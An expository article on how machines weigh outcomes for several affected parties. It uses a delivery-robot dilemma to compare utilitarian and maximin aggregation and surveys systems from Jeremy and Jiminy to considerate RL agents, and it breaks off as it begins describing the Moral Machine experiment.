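# Modelling Stakeholder Outcomes in Machine Moral Decision-Making

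## What it means to weigh outcomes for several parties

Machine moral decision-making is the selection, by software or a robot, of actions that leave some people better off and others worse off. It is part of machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) adopts an older definition of the field as the study of how machine behaviour affects human users and other machines. Even ordinary machines such as delivery robots raise moral problems. These robots now carry groceries and fast food along city sidewalks in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, and they share that narrow space with everyone else who needs it.

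Suppose a robot is carrying a prescription to a patient at home. A small child is standing in its way, and it has stopped across the top of a curb ramp. A woman in a power wheelchair is crossing the road and needs that ramp to reach the sidewalk. If the robot waits for the child to move, the woman is left in traffic. If it drives past the child at full speed, it frees the ramp and delivers on time, but it might hit the child. If it turns around and takes a longer route, the woman is held up for a few seconds and the patient gets the medicine late.

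Both the blocked ramp and the close pass have happened with real delivery robots. Girma (2020) recounts how Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a delivery robot on the curb cut she needed. She panicked and forced her chair up the curb beside it. Policy Options reports that a five-day study on an Arizona campus in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots.

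### Five steps

Any procedure that weighs outcomes for several parties has to do five things.

1. List the affected parties: every person or animal whose outcome changes with the machine's action.
2. Predict how each party fares under each available action.
3. Give each of those outcomes a number.
4. Combine the parties' numbers into one score per action.
5. Choose the action with the best score.

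Engineers can settle all five steps without writing any of them down. A robot whose only rule is to stop when something is in front of it computes no scores, but its designers have already decided who waits for whom. The philosopher James Moor, whose classification Tolmeijer and colleagues set out, would call this robot an implicit ethical agent, because safety concerns shaped its design but its software contains no ethics. An explicit ethical agent draws on ethical premises when it decides. Spelling out the five steps turns an implicit agent into an explicit one and lets other people see and dispute the premises.

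A party left off the list at the first step is ignored in every later calculation. Some affected parties are out of the robot's sight. A Chicago resident who campaigns against the robots told MyJoyOnline of reports that they had blocked emergency vehicles. If so, the patient waiting for the ambulance is one such party. Girma's own encounter involved an animal, her guide dog. A robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there.

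Predicting outcomes is mostly a matter of physics and measurement. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a 60 kg robot, similar in weight to commercial delivery robots, into a dummy the size of a child of three to five. A blow to the chest at 3.1 metres per second, a jogging pace, carried a 32.4% risk of serious injury. They found no significant risk of that injury at 1.5 metres per second and below, but when a dummy fell, its head struck the ground with serious results about as often after slow collisions as after fast ones. Even the forecast of what happens after contact is rough, because the tests used one size of child and Paez-Granados and Billard warn that injury data for young children are scarce. The robot also needs to estimate the chance of contact. If that chance is 15% when it drives past at full speed,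 a deliberately high figure that keeps the arithmetic readable, the child's risk of serious chest injury is 15% times 32.4%, or about 5%.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for better outcomes. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the usual way to value the action is its expected utility, the average of the utilities with each one weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act *A* is

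$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome if the agent performs *A*, and $U(o)$ is its utility. Let 100 stand for an undisturbed afternoon and −900 for a serious injury (both numbers are invented). If the robot drives past, the child's expected utility is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−900) = 50.

A designer needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order from best to worst. The encyclopedia's umbrella example shows why. The chance of rain is 60%. A walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three numbers are changed to 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4,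 so leaving it is better. The choice of zero and unit is free, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes which act comes out best for that person. The designer must therefore know both that the patient would rather have the medicine on time than late and how bad late is compared with something worse.

### Combining the numbers

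A social welfare function is a rule that combines one number per person into a single score for an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* writes it as $W(U_1(x),\dots,U_n(x))$, where *x* is the state of affairs and $U_i(x)$ is how well person *i* fares in it. The formula does not specify the form of *W*, which, according to John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, each person freely chooses based on ethical or political value judgements. The choice of *W* is therefore a moral one, even when the function takes only one line of code.

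Two forms serve as the basic examples. The utilitarian sum adds everyone's welfare:

$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(x)$$

Maximin scores an outcome by its worst-off party, and so picks the action under which that party fares best:

$$W(x) = \min_{i} U_i(x)$$

Both assume that 50 for the child and 50 for the patient mean the same level of welfare. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* identifies this assumption in the whole framework, and economists have long disputed it. If we accept it, invented numbers for the street corner give the following results.

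| Action | Patient | Wheelchair user | Child | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the ramp | 90 | 30 | 100 | 220 | 30 |
| Drive past the child | 100 | 100 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| Turn back | 60 | 80 | 100 | 240 | 60 |

Driving past the child gives the higher sum. Turning back is the maximin choice, because its worst outcome, the patient's 60, is better than the child's 50 from driving past. Both rules use the same forecasts and differ only in whether gains to the patient and the wheelchair user can make up for a danger to the child.

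Harsanyi defended the sum by imagining an observer who is equally likely to be any one of the people concerned. If that observer maximises expected utility, she picks the action with the highest average utility, which for a fixed number of people is also the action with the highest sum. An obvious objection, recorded in the encyclopedia, is that a sufficiently risk-averse observer would come arbitrarily close to maximin. Each rule also ignores a difference that most people would want to consider. The sum gives (1, 3, 5) and (3, 3, 3) the same score of 9, though only the second is equal. Maximin gives (1, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 6) the same score of 1, though the second is better for two people and worse for nobody. Economists have developed many rules that fall between these two.

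Risk complicates maximin further. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a welfare of 1 and the other 0. Each person's expected welfare is 0.5, so maximin applied to expectations scores the toss at 0.5. But one of them will end up with 0, so maximin applied to results scores it at 0. Total welfare is 1 whether the coin is tossed or the benefit is simply given to one of them, so adding up welfare gives no reason to prefer the toss. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to the sum in 1967. How to define social welfare under uncertainty remains an open question.

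In practice, giving the robot better actions to choose from may improve its decisions more than refining the formula. Suppose it could pass the child at walking pace, and the three parties would then score 95, 90 and 90, with the child's score allowing for a possible fall. The total is 275 and the lowest score is 90, so the rule that maximises the total and the rule that maximises the lowest score both choose this action.

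Some researchers doubt that the final step should be plain maximising. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot with enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to reach its charging station afterwards. If other emergencies are likely later, leaving to recharge can have the higher expected utility. They think the robot ought to stay, and that people would not trust one that left. They want explicit principles that rule some actions out, whatever the utilities. A defender of maximising can answer that lost trust is a bad outcome and belongs in the calculation. Baum and colleagues accept that this might work for a full moral agent with a morality based only on consequences, but they deny that existing machines are such agents or that most people hold such a morality. Their reply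 seems fair as far as it goes, but the choice of principles still has to be justified.

### Three quantities called "utility"

So far the numbers have stood for how well people fare. Writers on machine decisions also use "utility" for other things. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome advises against using the word for a person's good at all, because "good" and "wellbeing" already exist and the extra term has led to mistakes. Three quantities need separate names.

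Welfare is how well an affected party fares in an outcome. The child's drop from 100 to −900 is a loss of welfare, and its size does not depend on whether anyone is watching.

Moral weight is how much an observer counts a feature of an affected party, such as age, when choosing between outcomes. An onlooker at the corner may feel that harm to a child counts double. Doubling the child's column in the table gives driving past a score of 300 and turning back a score of 340, so the sum now favours turning back. Any weight above 1.2 has the same effect. The result changes because of how the onlooker weighs the child's injury, even though the injury itself is no worse.

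A policy preference is a consulted person's ranking or scoring of the ways the machine could decide. The same onlooker, asked how the company should program its robots, might want them to keep the same distance and speed around everybody. She may think that cameras will misjudge ages, or that a company's machine should not rank pedestrians. She can consistently give children extra weight herself and oppose a robot that does so.

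Actual residents hold views of this last kind. John Roberts, a Chicago campaigner, had to dodge a robot on a family walk, which was a small loss of welfare. He wants the city to suspend the robots until they have passed safety tests and clear rules exist, and his petition has about 4,400 signatures. Nobody could infer that demand from the inconvenience of one walk. Economists have made similar distinctions between the preferences of a single person. In a passage that Heath (1988) quotes, Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences, which may favour a person's own interests and those of people close to her, from her moral preferences. Amartya Sen proposed three rankings per person: one for narrow self-interest, one that adds sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both.

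The distinction matters because any of the three can be added up in the same way. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) names votes, preferences, judgements and welfare as different inputs that a collective procedure may combine. Adding up people's welfare gives an estimate of which action is best for those it affects. Adding up policy preferences identifies the rule that the consulted people jointly favour, and some of them may never use that sidewalk. Mixing the two can count the same concern twice, as when respondents rank the policies with children's safety in mind and a designer then doubles the weight given to the child's welfare.

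### What people judge and what is right

Surveys measure moral weights and policy preferences. The best known, the Moral Machine, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Even a very large survey showing that most respondents favour an action would not establish that a machine ought to take it. Similarly, expected utility theory often predicts people's choices badly, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on it observes, this leaves open whether people should follow the theory. Accurate predictions of people's choices would not make those choices right either.

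After a delivery robot and a man with cerebral palsy collided in 2025, some online commenters declared themselves "team robot" and others disparaged his disability, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). A survey of those commenters would have produced genuine data about their opinions but no information about how the collision affected the man. Their opinions would also have been a poor reason for a designer to give him less room.

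Public judgements are still worth consulting, even if they may be wrong. They can reveal considerations that engineers missed, and people who must live alongside a machine have some claim to a say in its rules. Where people disagree, some writers conclude that the machine should not act on its own at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that keeping machines idle gives up whatever good they would have done, and that declining to act is also a moral choice. The robot at the street corner, for example, still blocks the ramp if it does nothing.

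## Agents whose designers supply the values

A designer can program a theory of ethics into a machine directly, which researchers call a top-down approach, or have the machine derive its values from examples, which they call bottom-up. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in a 2020 literature survey. One of the simplest is Jeremy, a top-down program. A person has to carry out the first three of the five steps, and Jeremy then combines the numbers and picks an action.

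### Jeremy and the duty systems

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built Jeremy in the mid-2000s. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure, counting everyone it affects equally. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as a kind of arithmetic. For each possible action, the user enters three figures per person: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, its duration (in days, for example), and the probability that it will occur. The program then computes

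$$\text{Total net pleasure} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{intensity}_i \times \text{duration}_i \times \text{probability}_i$$

and recommends the action with the highest total. Here is the calculation for two of the delivery robot's options at the street corner. The figures are invented, apart from the 5% risk to the child, which comes from the earlier estimate.

| Action | Patient | Wheelchair user | Child | Total |
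|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the child | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | −2 × 30 × 0.05 = −3 | −2 |
| Turn back | −1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 | −1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |

Jeremy would recommend turning back, but this depends on the guess that a chest injury causes 30 days of misery. If the user entered anything under 14.5 days, Jeremy would recommend driving past the child.

Jeremy's makers thought that a program could follow the theory better than a person can, because it makes no arithmetic mistakes, is impartial, and can prompt the user to consider actions she had overlooked. They treated gathering the figures as a separate problem for artificial intelligence research. That is a reasonable scope for a prototype, but most of what could go wrong at the street corner lies in gathering those figures.

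Because the formula's intensity scale stops at −2, a day of agony counts only twice as much as a day of mild discomfort. A painless death causes no displeasure, so the formula includes the loss only if the user counts, for every other action, the decades of pleasure the child would go on to have. Small pleasures also add up, so thirty-one bystanders who each enjoy a mild pleasure for a tenth of a day would outweigh the child's −3. Critics of act utilitarianism object that it can sacrifice one person's rights to a greater total, and that it ignores what people deserve, which depends on their past actions.

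Anderson, Anderson and Armen responded to these criticisms by building a second system, W.D., named for the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several *prima facie* duties, which are binding unless a stronger duty overrides them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes two successors that apply this idea to medicine. MedEthEx gives advice on biomedical dilemmas, and EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication. Both give each duty a weight, add up how well each action satisfies the weighted duties, and choose the action with the highest sum.

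Suppose a patient refuses a heart tablet, and the machine can either accept her refusal or report it to her doctor. Avoiding harm has a weight of 3, respecting her autonomy 2 and doing good 1, and each option is scored from −1 to 1 on each duty (these numbers are again invented). Reporting scores −1 on autonomy and 1 on the other two, for a total of −2 + 3 + 1 = 2. Accepting the refusal reverses each score and totals −2, so the machine should report it. If the tablet is only a vitamin, skipping it does no harm, so both harm scores become zero. Reporting then totals −1 and accepting totals 1, so the machine should accept her refusal.

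These scores do not measure welfare. The autonomy score, for example, depends on whether the machine respected the patient's refusal, not on whether the missed tablet hurts her. Designers do not have to set every weight by hand. W.D., MedEthEx and EthEl learn from example dilemmas which of two actions takes precedence, by searching for logical rules consistent with the examples. Somebody must still supply the right answers to those examples. In GenEth, a later system of the same type, professional ethicists do so, as Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre note in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2019).

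### Robots that simulate what will happen

A robot on a sidewalk has to predict the consequences of its actions itself, because it cannot wait for someone to type them in. The roboticist Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" is an on-board simulator that makes these predictions. Its inputs are the positions of everything the robot can sense, a model of how those things move, and a score for each kind of outcome. The robot simulates each available action briefly into the future, checks what happens to itself and to the people nearby, and takes the action with the best simulated result. It then senses the world again and repeats the cycle. Liao and colleagues list a related design, by Vanderelst and Winfield, among the early prototypes of machine morality.

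This automates the prediction step, but the quality of the model limits the quality of the predictions. A simulator that covers only the next two seconds and a ten-metre radius would include the child and the wheelchair user but not an ambulance one street away.

The choice is harder when two people are walking towards danger and the robot can reach only one. If both lives have the same score, the robot chooses whoever it is more likely to reach. Say the first simulation gives a 52% chance of reaching Ana and 50% for Ben, so the robot sets off towards Ana. She changes pace slightly, the next simulation gives 49% and 51%, and the robot turns around. If this happens enough times, the robot runs out of time to reach either of them. The failure comes from reconsidering a near-tie several times a second, not from scoring the two lives equally. A crude rule that the robot must stick with its first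 choice unless the odds change a great deal would save more people.

Maximin would not help here. Someone is left behind whether the robot saves one person or nobody, so both outcomes get the same score.

### The Jiminy advisor

Every design so far needs a common scale. Liao and colleagues wanted a machine that could combine the views of parties who may not even share a theory of ethics. Their architecture, named Jiminy after Pinocchio's cricket, gives each stakeholder an "avatar", a program inside the machine that contributes that stakeholder's norms and arguments. They reject both majority voting among the avatars and a fixed rule that the law always overrides the user or the reverse.

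Their worked case is a smart home whose sensors detect marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The avatars and the house's own observations produce five arguments:

- A, from the parents: this is bad behaviour, so the house should tell them, and once they know it should not call the police.
- B, from the law: a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police.
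- C, from the manufacturer: the house should treat its customers well, which means protecting their privacy unless the law requires a report.
- D, from the teenager: if the marijuana is medical, the house cannot infer that smoking it is illegal.
- E, from observation: the use is recreational.

Some of these arguments "attack" others, meaning that the two cannot both be accepted. A and C conflict with B. D attacks the inference in B from smoking to illegality, and E defeats D. The program looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and counter every attack from outside, and it finds two. The house calls the police under the set containing B and E, but not under the set containing A, C and E.

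To choose between them, the program compares the values behind the norms, which Liao and colleagues rank in this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They offer two principles for comparing sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, a set ranks at least as high as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one that is at least as important. The police set ranks higher because it includes legality, the most important value. Under the "elitist" principle, a set ranks at least as high as another if all of its values are at least as important as some single value in the other set. The two sets tie because both contain health, the least important value. Whether the house can choose at all therefore depends on a technical decision that few parents would know about. The result also depends on the ranking, since the house would not involve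 the police under the democratic principle if responsibility and legality swapped places.

Facts can resolve the conflict without any ranking. If the marijuana turns out to be medical, E no longer applies, D defeats B, and only the set without the police remains. The machine can explain its decision by tracing which arguments it accepted and what defeated the rest, which is easier for a family to follow than a sum of weighted pleasures.

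The drawback is that the network of arguments leaves out magnitudes. It does not distinguish a friendly warning from a criminal record, or include the probability that the sensor made a mistake. The calculation also omits how the teenager would fare under each option. The parents' norm about the police is closer to a policy preference than to a measure of welfare.

Dyoub and colleagues report that the computer scientist Marek Sergot thought the argumentation approach worked poorly and did not scale, so he reworked a different dilemma, about diabetics who need insulin.

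*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy as a procedure with a fixed order. The advisor first checks whether the arguments already resolve the dilemma, then combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their pooled expertise resolves it. Only if both attempts fail does it apply rules that say whose view takes precedence in that context. Somebody has to write those rules in advance, because the decision may have to be made too quickly to message the stakeholders. Liao and colleagues expect manufacturers and users to write down their norms beforehand, but admit that nobody has worked out what such a document should look like. They also note that a user who submits her norms last, having seen everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage.

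### Agents that learn to consider others

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- *S*, the set of states, or possible situations;
- *A*, the set of actions;
- *T*, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action;
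- *r*, the reward function, which gives a number for each move from one state to another;
- γ, the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. The value function of a policy π gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows π from then on:

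$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

The value function adds up the discounted rewards an agent expects from a state onward, not just the reward for a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that is sure to receive rewards of −1, −1 and then 10 starts from a state worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

The designer writes the agent's reward. If it covers only deliveries, a robot will learn to block a wheelchair ramp whenever that saves a second. Some researchers have tried to prevent such side effects by penalising an agent for reducing its own future options. That would not help a wheelchair user, since a robot parked on the ramp keeps all its own options open. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes that the agent consider how its actions affect other people's futures.

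In their basic setup, the agent finishes its task and others then use the same space. The agent does not know exactly who will come or what they will want. It has a list of possible value functions *V*, each with a probability *P(V)*. Until it finishes, it receives only its ordinary reward $r_1$, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_1$. When it finishes in a final state *s'*, it also receives a share of what those who come later can expect:

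$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Alamdari and colleagues call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients". With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent is entirely self-centred. Raising $\alpha_2$ makes it give up more for others, and with $\alpha_1 = 0$ it ignores its own reward. For a working robot, though, $r_1$ is a score for the operator's task, so a "selfless" robot gives up its operator's interests. The designer sets $\alpha_2$, which acts as a moral weight.

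They tested the idea in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. In the main one, which resembles Minecraft, two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory in order to make a box. An agent loses 1 point for every step. When the agents took turns and $\alpha_2$ was zero, the first agent left with the key. With a small positive value, it put the key back. With larger values, it carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent, losing more points than the next agent would have lost by fetching them. The combined reward was highest at a middle value of $\alpha_2$.

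When both agents worked at the same time, there were three patterns of behaviour:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

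The rewards determine the thresholds. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight on the second agent's reward exceeds 1/90. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so this is worthwhile only when the second agent's reward counts for more than the first's. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a case where almost any concern for others would be enough. The experiments show that the coefficients work as intended, but they offer little guidance on choosing one when one agent's loss is close to the other's gain.

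A garden example shows how concern for one party can burden another. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. The acting agent tramples the garden if it gives agent 2 no weight, and walks around it if the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the long way too. Preventing one trespass is worth 20 times the weight to the acting agent, so the fence is worthwhile only if the weight exceeds 2.5, even before counting agent 3's extra steps.

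Alamdari and colleagues also tried other ways to combine the value functions. In one example, an agent played with a doll and then chose where to leave it for the others. An agent that maximised the expected value left it near most of them. An agent that considered only the worst case placed it to suit whoever was farthest away. A third agent, which penalised losses relative to the starting point and gave no credit for gains, left the doll where it was because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

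The version of maximin for named individuals multiplies each party's expected return by that party's coefficient and gives priority to the party with the lowest result. When returns are negative, as in these gridworlds, a higher coefficient makes a party look worse off and so raises its priority. When returns are positive, the effect reverses, and an engineer who reused the formula would give less priority to the people she meant to protect. For example, a party with a return of 10 and a coefficient of 2 counts as 20, so it loses priority to a party with a return of 15 and a coefficient of 1.

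The agent can also avoid the penalty for what it leaves behind by never finishing, since that penalty applies only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot benefit the agent if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and some policy always finishes, because an agent that goes on forever then builds up an infinite loss. If any of these conditions fails, never finishing may still benefit the agent.

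Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. First, different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten would make her count ten times as much in the robot's choices, and they doubt that there is a general way to correct this through the coefficients. Second, they did not investigate where a realistic set of value functions would come from.

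### Does this serve people with different values?

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, argue that the same method suits a world where people's values differ. In their view, an agent should pursue its goals in a way that adds to everyone's welfare and leaves others able to pursue their own goals, but it need not conform to other people's preferences or to social norms. They imagine a robot chef in a student kitchen that cleans up, leaves some milk, and keeps allergens away from food an allergic student might eat, because each of these affects what the next person can do there.

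The designer can give separate coefficients to individuals or groups, put more weight on those who stand to do worst, or use a vote to settle a group's collective value function. The agent can also do without value functions and instead count the activities it leaves possible for others. For example, if it leaves a pan clean, someone else can still use it to cook dinner.

The 2024 argument relies on the earlier experiments and adds no new ones. It works best when students want different things from the kitchen, but they may also disagree about how the robot should behave. One may think allergies should come first, while another thinks the robot should treat everyone the same. Neither opinion appears in a value function that records how each student fares, so whoever sets the coefficients decides the dispute for them.

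### Planning under several moral theories

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) deal with moral disagreement directly. They object to forcing every outcome onto one scale, as many earlier planners did by maximising expected utility. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they think few people would accept.

The "multi-moral Markov decision process" replaces the single reward with several moral considerations, each recorded in its own form, such as a number or a yes or no. The system uses moral theories to evaluate plans against these considerations. The people who approve the system can rank the theories, giving some the same rank if they are unsure.

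The test case comes from the legal scholar Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house. In the simplest version, Hal's next supply is two hours away, and each hour he waits brings a 60% chance of death, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility of stealing is

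$$0.6(0) + 0.15(-10) + 0.15(-10) + 0.1(-20) = -5$$

Waiting for both hours gives 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, so a utilitarian would steal. Under a theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law, Hal would wait.

When the theories have equal rank, the planner uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. For each possible outcome of a plan, it checks whether Hal would have good reason to regret his choice. A theory gives rise to an objection only if another plan could have led to a better result and was also the better choice beforehand. Suppose Hal waits and dies. There is a utilitarian objection, because stealing could have saved him and had the higher expected utility. If he steals and both of them die, there is no utilitarian objection, because waiting could have turned out better but had the lower expected utility. The planner multiplies the probability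 of each outcome by the number of objections to it and adds up the results. It then chooses the plan with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call "non-acceptability".

They then ran a larger version that covered 200 minutes in 10-minute steps. In this version, Hal might get caught and could leave money for Carla.

| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
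| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |

Ranking theories avoids having to put them on a common scale, but the top theory then overrides the others whatever the stakes. Putting Hal first would justify any risk to Carla for any chance of saving him, while putting Carla first would require Hal to stay at home however small the danger to her.

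In another run, Kolker and colleagues replaced the ban with a rule that allows stealing if Hal pays. Hal left as much money as he could, and non-acceptability was 0.147, down from 0.237. They attribute the fall to the payment, but they also ranked Carla's welfare below the other two theories in this run, so the payment may not explain all of it.

The planner can also include ordinary goals and costs, as a self-driving car would need. An agent that keeps finding good deeds to do may never finish its job, so Kolker and colleagues set a budget. In the insulin case, the goal was to get insulin, every step cost 1, and the budget was 18.5. Waiting out the 200 minutes takes 20 steps, which exceeded the budget. With Carla's welfare as the only moral theory, the planner now chose a plan that put her at some risk, though waiting would have put her at none. Non-acceptability was zero, and it remained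 zero when they added the ban on stealing, because no plan within the budget was better on either count. A plan can therefore score zero simply because the designers had already excluded better ones.

Each experiment took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. The evidence that it chooses well is thin, because the main result comes from one dilemma whose probabilities they made up, and they judge it by whether it matches intuition.

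Another approach gives each moral theory a credence, a degree of belief that it is correct, and weights its verdicts by that credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes adjusting these credences to the situation while the machine is running. For example, the machine would give utilitarianism a lower credence when it has little time to compute or when distant consequences are very uncertain.

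A small change in credence can reverse a decision. Utilitarianism favours stealing the insulin by 3.4 points, the gap between −5 and −8.4. Suppose that the ban on stealing counts against it by 4 points on the same scale. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the ban, stealing wins by 2.04 to 1.6. At 0.5 each, it loses by 1.7 to 2. The figure of 4 is invented, and a real system would need some basis for it. It is also unclear what the adjustment means, because a shortage of computing time is a good reason to distrust the machine's utilitarian estimate but not to think utilitarianism less likely to be true.

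### Who supplies the values?

All of these designs depend on information that the machine cannot work out itself. Jeremy needs intensities and durations, and the duty systems need weights or the verdicts of ethicists. A consequence engine needs scores for the outcomes it simulates. Jiminy needs norms and a ranking of values, and a considerate agent needs other people's value functions. Kolker's planner needs a list of theories, their ranks and a budget. More computing power would improve the predictions and speed up the search, but it would not supply any of these inputs.

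Researchers have proposed different people to choose the values. Liao and colleagues expect the authorities that certify a product to rank the values, though users might choose their own ranking for something as harmless as a smart home. They also suggest that the machine may need another layer of argument to settle the ranking, which would again raise the question of who chooses the values. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to whoever must approve the system, whether owners, regulators or the people it affects. These groups have different interests. Carla, for example, would probably not choose the same ranking as Hal.

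A few methods are designed to work without asking anyone what they value. Bussmann and colleagues, whose work Alamdari and colleagues review, have the agent imagine swapping places with another and estimate the reward it would then receive. This works only if the two want some of the same things. For example, a delivery robot that imagined itself in the road below the blocked ramp would conclude only that it had lost a few seconds. Du and colleagues had an assistant increase a person's ability to control her surroundings without guessing what she wanted to do with it. In some tests this performed better than methods that try to infer the person's goal, but it still assumes that she needs more control.

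Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn value functions by observing its environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing. They warn that if the estimates are wrong, designers may believe a policy protects people's wellbeing when it does not. Crowdsourced value functions would measure strangers' moral weights or policy preferences instead of the welfare of the people affected.

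## The Moral Machine experiment and what it measured

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched it in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed these decisions in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

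The Moral Machine experiment took the form of a game because an ordinary survey can test only two or three features of an accident at a time. Combining a dozen features produces millions of possible accidents, and comparing countries multiplies the number of answers needed. A website that people visited for fun and shared with friends could collect that many.

### The platform

Each scenario shows a car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The respondent sees a picture of each outcome and clicks on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Each group has between one and five characters, drawn from twenty types: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, male and female athletes, executives and doctors, a homeless person,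 a criminal, a dog and a cat. No outcome leaves a character merely injured, and respondents have no option to decline to choose or to toss a coin.

A session has 13 scenarios, two testing each of six features (species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one that is completely random. All scenarios also vary in three other ways: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These rules allow about 26 million scenarios, excluding the completely random ones.

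In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy in the car. A respondent who chooses the first outcome may care about the boy, the law, the passengers or the number of years left to live. A single click is not enough to separate these reasons, but researchers can estimate each feature's effect from millions of clicks, with the features shuffled each time.

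The rules for pairing characters affect what the results mean. In the age scenarios, the site matches a boy with a man, a man with an elderly man, or a boy with an elderly man, so the "younger" character is sometimes an adult. In the scenarios about numbers, the larger group contains an exact copy of the smaller one plus some extra characters, so they test whether people would rather save a man and a girl than the man alone, not whether people would let one child die to save three pensioners.

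### How to read an AMCE

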